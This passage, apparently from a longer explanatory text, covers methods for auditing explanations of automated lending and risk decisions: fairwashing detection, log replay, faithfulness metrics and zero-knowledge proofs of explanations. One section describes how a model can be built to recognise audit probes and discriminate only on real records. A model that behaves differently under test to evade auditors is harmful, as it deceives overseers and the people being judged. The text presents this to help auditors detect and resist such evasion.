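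These measures can detect a false reason but not an uninformative one. The explanation "Your score was below 620" has perfect sufficiency because the lender refused everyone who scored below 620. Shapley explanations have perfect consistency because their shares always add up to the gap in the score, but any other division of that gap would also be perfectly consistent, even one that assigned all of it to the wrong factor.

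Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove how much data this kind of pooling can require. They study explanations that describe a model only for cases similar to one person's. To check such an explanation, an auditor needs cases from other people in the region it covers. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest such region. If that region contains one person in a million, the auditor needs roughly a million cases or more.

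The region an explanation covers can be much smaller than that. In one artificial dataset with d inputs, a simple linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 inputs, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify such explanations and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their proof assumes that cases arrive at random, so it doesn't rule out testing with matched pairs, where the tester chooses the cases. Written rules that cover many cases also remain fairly easy to check. The hypothetical lender's bankruptcy rule applies to a tenth of all applicants, so a few hundred decisions would be enough to check whether the lender follows it.

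### Checking a published rule list

Pooled decisions can also help detect fairwashing of the kind that LaundryML automates. In FRAUD-Detect, a test developed by Shamsabadi and colleagues, people who have complained give the auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor runs the published surrogate on the same data and compares its errors between groups.

For each group, the auditor calculates what share of the model's approvals the surrogate also approves, what share of the model's refusals it approves, and the two corresponding shares for refusals by the surrogate. The difference between the groups is measured by

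divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is each of the four rates in one group and q is the same rate in the other. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

Divergence distinguishes the two rule lists in the earlier lending example, which have the same fidelity because each matched the model for 900 of 1,000 applicants. The list with evenly spread errors approved 90 per cent of the applicants the model approved and 10 per cent of those it refused, among both men and women, so its divergence is 0. The other list made no errors about men but approved a third of the women the model refused, so its divergence is about 0.41, with men as the first group.

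In tests on COMPAS data, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that divergence rose as fairwashing became more severe. A decision tree that showed half the racial gap of an honest tree had four times the divergence. They also considered a company that knows about the test and tries to pass it. In one case, the company's model had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could publish a surrogate with no gap and still pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, half the real one.

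A lower threshold would catch more fairwashing, but it would also flag some honest companies. Their surrogates make errors too, and when one group is small, error rates can differ between groups by chance.

The test works only if the auditor has the real decisions. A company that controls all the auditor's evidence could supply fairer answers than its customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model, that an auditor can't detect fairwashing without an outside reference, and calculates how much data from a trusted second source the auditor would need. In FRAUD-Detect, the complainants' records provide that reference.

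### Replaying cases from the logs

An auditor with the system's logs can test which component was decisive, provided they have the inputs to each decision and the versions of the rules and the model in use at the time. The auditor first reruns the cases unchanged. If the results don't match the recorded decisions, something is missing from the logs, such as a manual override, and the auditor needs to find it before going further.

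The auditor then removes a rule or fixes the learned output, reruns the cases and counts how many decisions change. For the hypothetical lender's 1,000 applicants, the counts would be:

| Change to the system | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Remove the bankruptcy rule | 30 |
| Set every score above 620 | 300 |
| Do both | 400 |

The first two counts add up to only 330, because the 70 bankrupt applicants who also had low scores appear only in the third.

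The result also depends on the value at which the auditor fixes the score. Setting every score below 620 would change 600 decisions, because the lender would refuse everyone. A better method is to shuffle the scores among the 900 scored applicants, which keeps the number of refusals the same. About 200 applicants would switch from refusal to approval, and about 200 would do the reverse. These changes show how much the lender's choice of whom to approve depends on applicants' individual scores.

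Replay can't show whether the scores make sense, since shuffling random scores would change just as many decisions. The method also relies on accurate logs, so the auditor should compare a sample of them with letters that customers have kept.

### Measuring what the rules leave unexplained

A single number can summarise how much the rules on plain facts reveal about the decisions:

residual = H(D|F) / H(D)

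D is the decision, and F records which rules on raw facts fired. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when an outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. H(D|F) is the average uncertainty left in the decision once we know which rules fired. The residual is 0 if knowing F always determines the decision and 1 if it gives no information about the decision.

The lender refuses 400 of its 1,000 applicants, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. The bankruptcy rule removes all the uncertainty for the 100 bankrupt applicants. The lender refuses a third of the other 900, which leaves 0.918 bits for each of them. The average over all applicants is 0.9 × 0.918, or 0.826 bits. The residual is 0.826 / 0.971, so the rule leaves about 85 per cent of the uncertainty unexplained.

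F has to exclude threshold rules because they bring the learned score into the calculation. If F included "refuse if the score is below 620", the residual would be 0, and the lender could report that its rules explained everything. Rules that use learned labels have to be excluded for the same reason.

The residual is useful for comparing systems. Suppose another lender also refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, but 300 of them because of a bankruptcy and 100 because of a low score. Its residual is about 43 per cent, half that of the first lender.

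But a low residual doesn't prove that the rules caused the decisions. A surrogate tree can predict a system's decisions well without playing any part in them, so an auditor should also remove the rules and rerun the cases to see whether the decisions change. The residual can also be too low by chance. Twenty rules can fire in more than a million combinations, and if every applicant in a sample has a different combination, the rules will seem to determine every decision. Testing the same combinations on new applicants would reveal the problem.

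An average can also hide differences between groups. One COMPAS hybrid described earlier had no rule covering defendants under 24, so the residual for them was 100 per cent, however low it was for everyone else.

### Auditing learned labels

When a rule depends on a learned label, the auditor needs to know whether the label was right. Auditors usually have people label a sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, then compare their labels with the model's. Two people should label each case separately, because a disagreement between them may mean that the category is unclear.

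The sample has to include cases the model did not flag. In the earlier chatbot example, a classifier flagged 386 of 10,000 messages as requests for medical advice and was wrong about 196 of them. A random sample of 50 flagged messages would make the high rate of false flags obvious. But the classifier also missed 10 real requests among the other 9,614 messages, and a random sample of 200 unflagged messages would probably contain none of them. The auditor could check more of the messages the classifier almost flagged, but this would miss mistakes it made with high confidence.

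After people correct the labels, the auditor can rerun the cases and count how many decisions change. Label errors that change no decision can still make the stated reason false, so the auditor should report them separately.

### Changing the cited factors

An auditor who can run the model can test an explanation of a single decision by changing the factors it cites. Let s(x) be the model's score in favour of the decision, and let R be the set of cited factors. Two common measures are

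sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency is good because it means the cited factors support the decision almost as strongly as the whole record does. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the decision loses much of its support without the cited factors. Dasgupta and colleagues use the name "sufficiency" for a different measure, which compares different people.

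Explanations that give each factor a number can also be tested by

infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

The auditor alters the record in many ways, uses the explanation's numbers to predict how much each alteration will change the model's score, and compares the predictions with the actual changes. Infidelity measures the gap between the two, so a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

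The bankrupt applicants show how the first two measures can give different results. For the 70 who also had low scores, bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, so the explanation "you were refused because of your bankruptcy" does as well as possible on sufficiency. But it fails on comprehensiveness, because removing the bankruptcy doesn't change the decision. For the other 30, the explanation does well on both measures.

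Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 when four facts are present. Removing one fact at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three explanations assigns numbers to the facts and cites the two with the highest numbers.

| Numbers for facts 1 to 4 | Facts cited | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
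|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations does best on a different measure. The first correctly predicts the effect of removing any single fact, but the two facts it cites produce a score of only 1 by themselves. The two facts cited by the second produce a score of 7 by themselves, the highest of the three pairs. Removing the two facts cited by the third lowers the score from 20 to 1, the largest drop.

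Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is always correct. A list of factors can mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and a test has to match the intended meaning. Their conclusion is sensible, but it lets a company report whichever measure makes its explanations look best. An auditor should therefore choose and justify the measure before seeing any results.

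### Reading a model's internal activity

All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine the activity inside a neural network, for example by training tools that translate it into text. In principle, such a tool could reveal that a language model was using an applicant's religion even if its written reasoning mentioned only debt.

But such a translation also comes from a learned system, so it needs to be tested too. If a tool reports that religion influenced a decision, a researcher can change the religion in the application and see whether the decision changes.

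### Models that recognise a test

Removing or altering factors often produces records that don't look like those of real people. A dishonest company can exploit this by adding a detector that separates real records from altered ones, so that its model discriminates only on the real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) introduced this attack on LIME and SHAP, described earlier, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to foil it.

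Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using real records. Replaying logged cases meets this requirement as long as the auditor changes a rule or a score and leaves the applicant's data alone. Matched pairs can also use values from real people, but they then reveal less. When Le Merrer and Trédan gave one forbidden attribute a random value, the decision changed 8.1 per cent of the time. When they used values from real people, changing a single attribute altered at most 2.3 per cent of decisions. However, the random values also produced artificial profiles that a company might notice.

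### Proving which model produced an explanation

A company can also cheat by using one model for decisions and another for explanations, as in the bouncer problem. Inspecting the model would expose this, but companies usually want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic method that lets a customer check the explanation without seeing the model.

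The company first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's internal numbers. The string doesn't reveal those numbers, but if the company later changes them, the string will no longer match. When a customer applies, the company sends a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the model's numbers, that the company produced the explanation by running a stated method on the committed model.

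The method is a version of LIME, which relies on random changes to the applicant's record. A company could try many sets of random changes and keep the one that gave the most convenient explanation. The method prevents this by making the changes depend on two random numbers, one that the company committed to in advance and one that the customer supplies.

Yadav and colleagues tested small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. A proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes in size. A customer could therefore check one easily, but the company would need a lot of computing power to produce one for every applicant. Converting the networks to the number format that the proofs require lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

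A variant of LIME handles applicants far from the boundary between approval and refusal. Small changes to such a person's record never change the decision, so ordinary LIME has nothing to explain. The variant moves away from the record in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the model at the nearest such point. In tests, its proofs took almost five minutes.

A valid proof shows that the company used the committed model and followed the stated method, but not that the method gives faithful explanations. A company could still train a model to discriminate while producing harmless explanations. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a further proof of how the company trained the model could prevent this. In a hybrid system, the proof covers only the learned component. If a written rule overrides the model's output, the customer could receive a valid proof for an explanation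 of a result the company didn't use.
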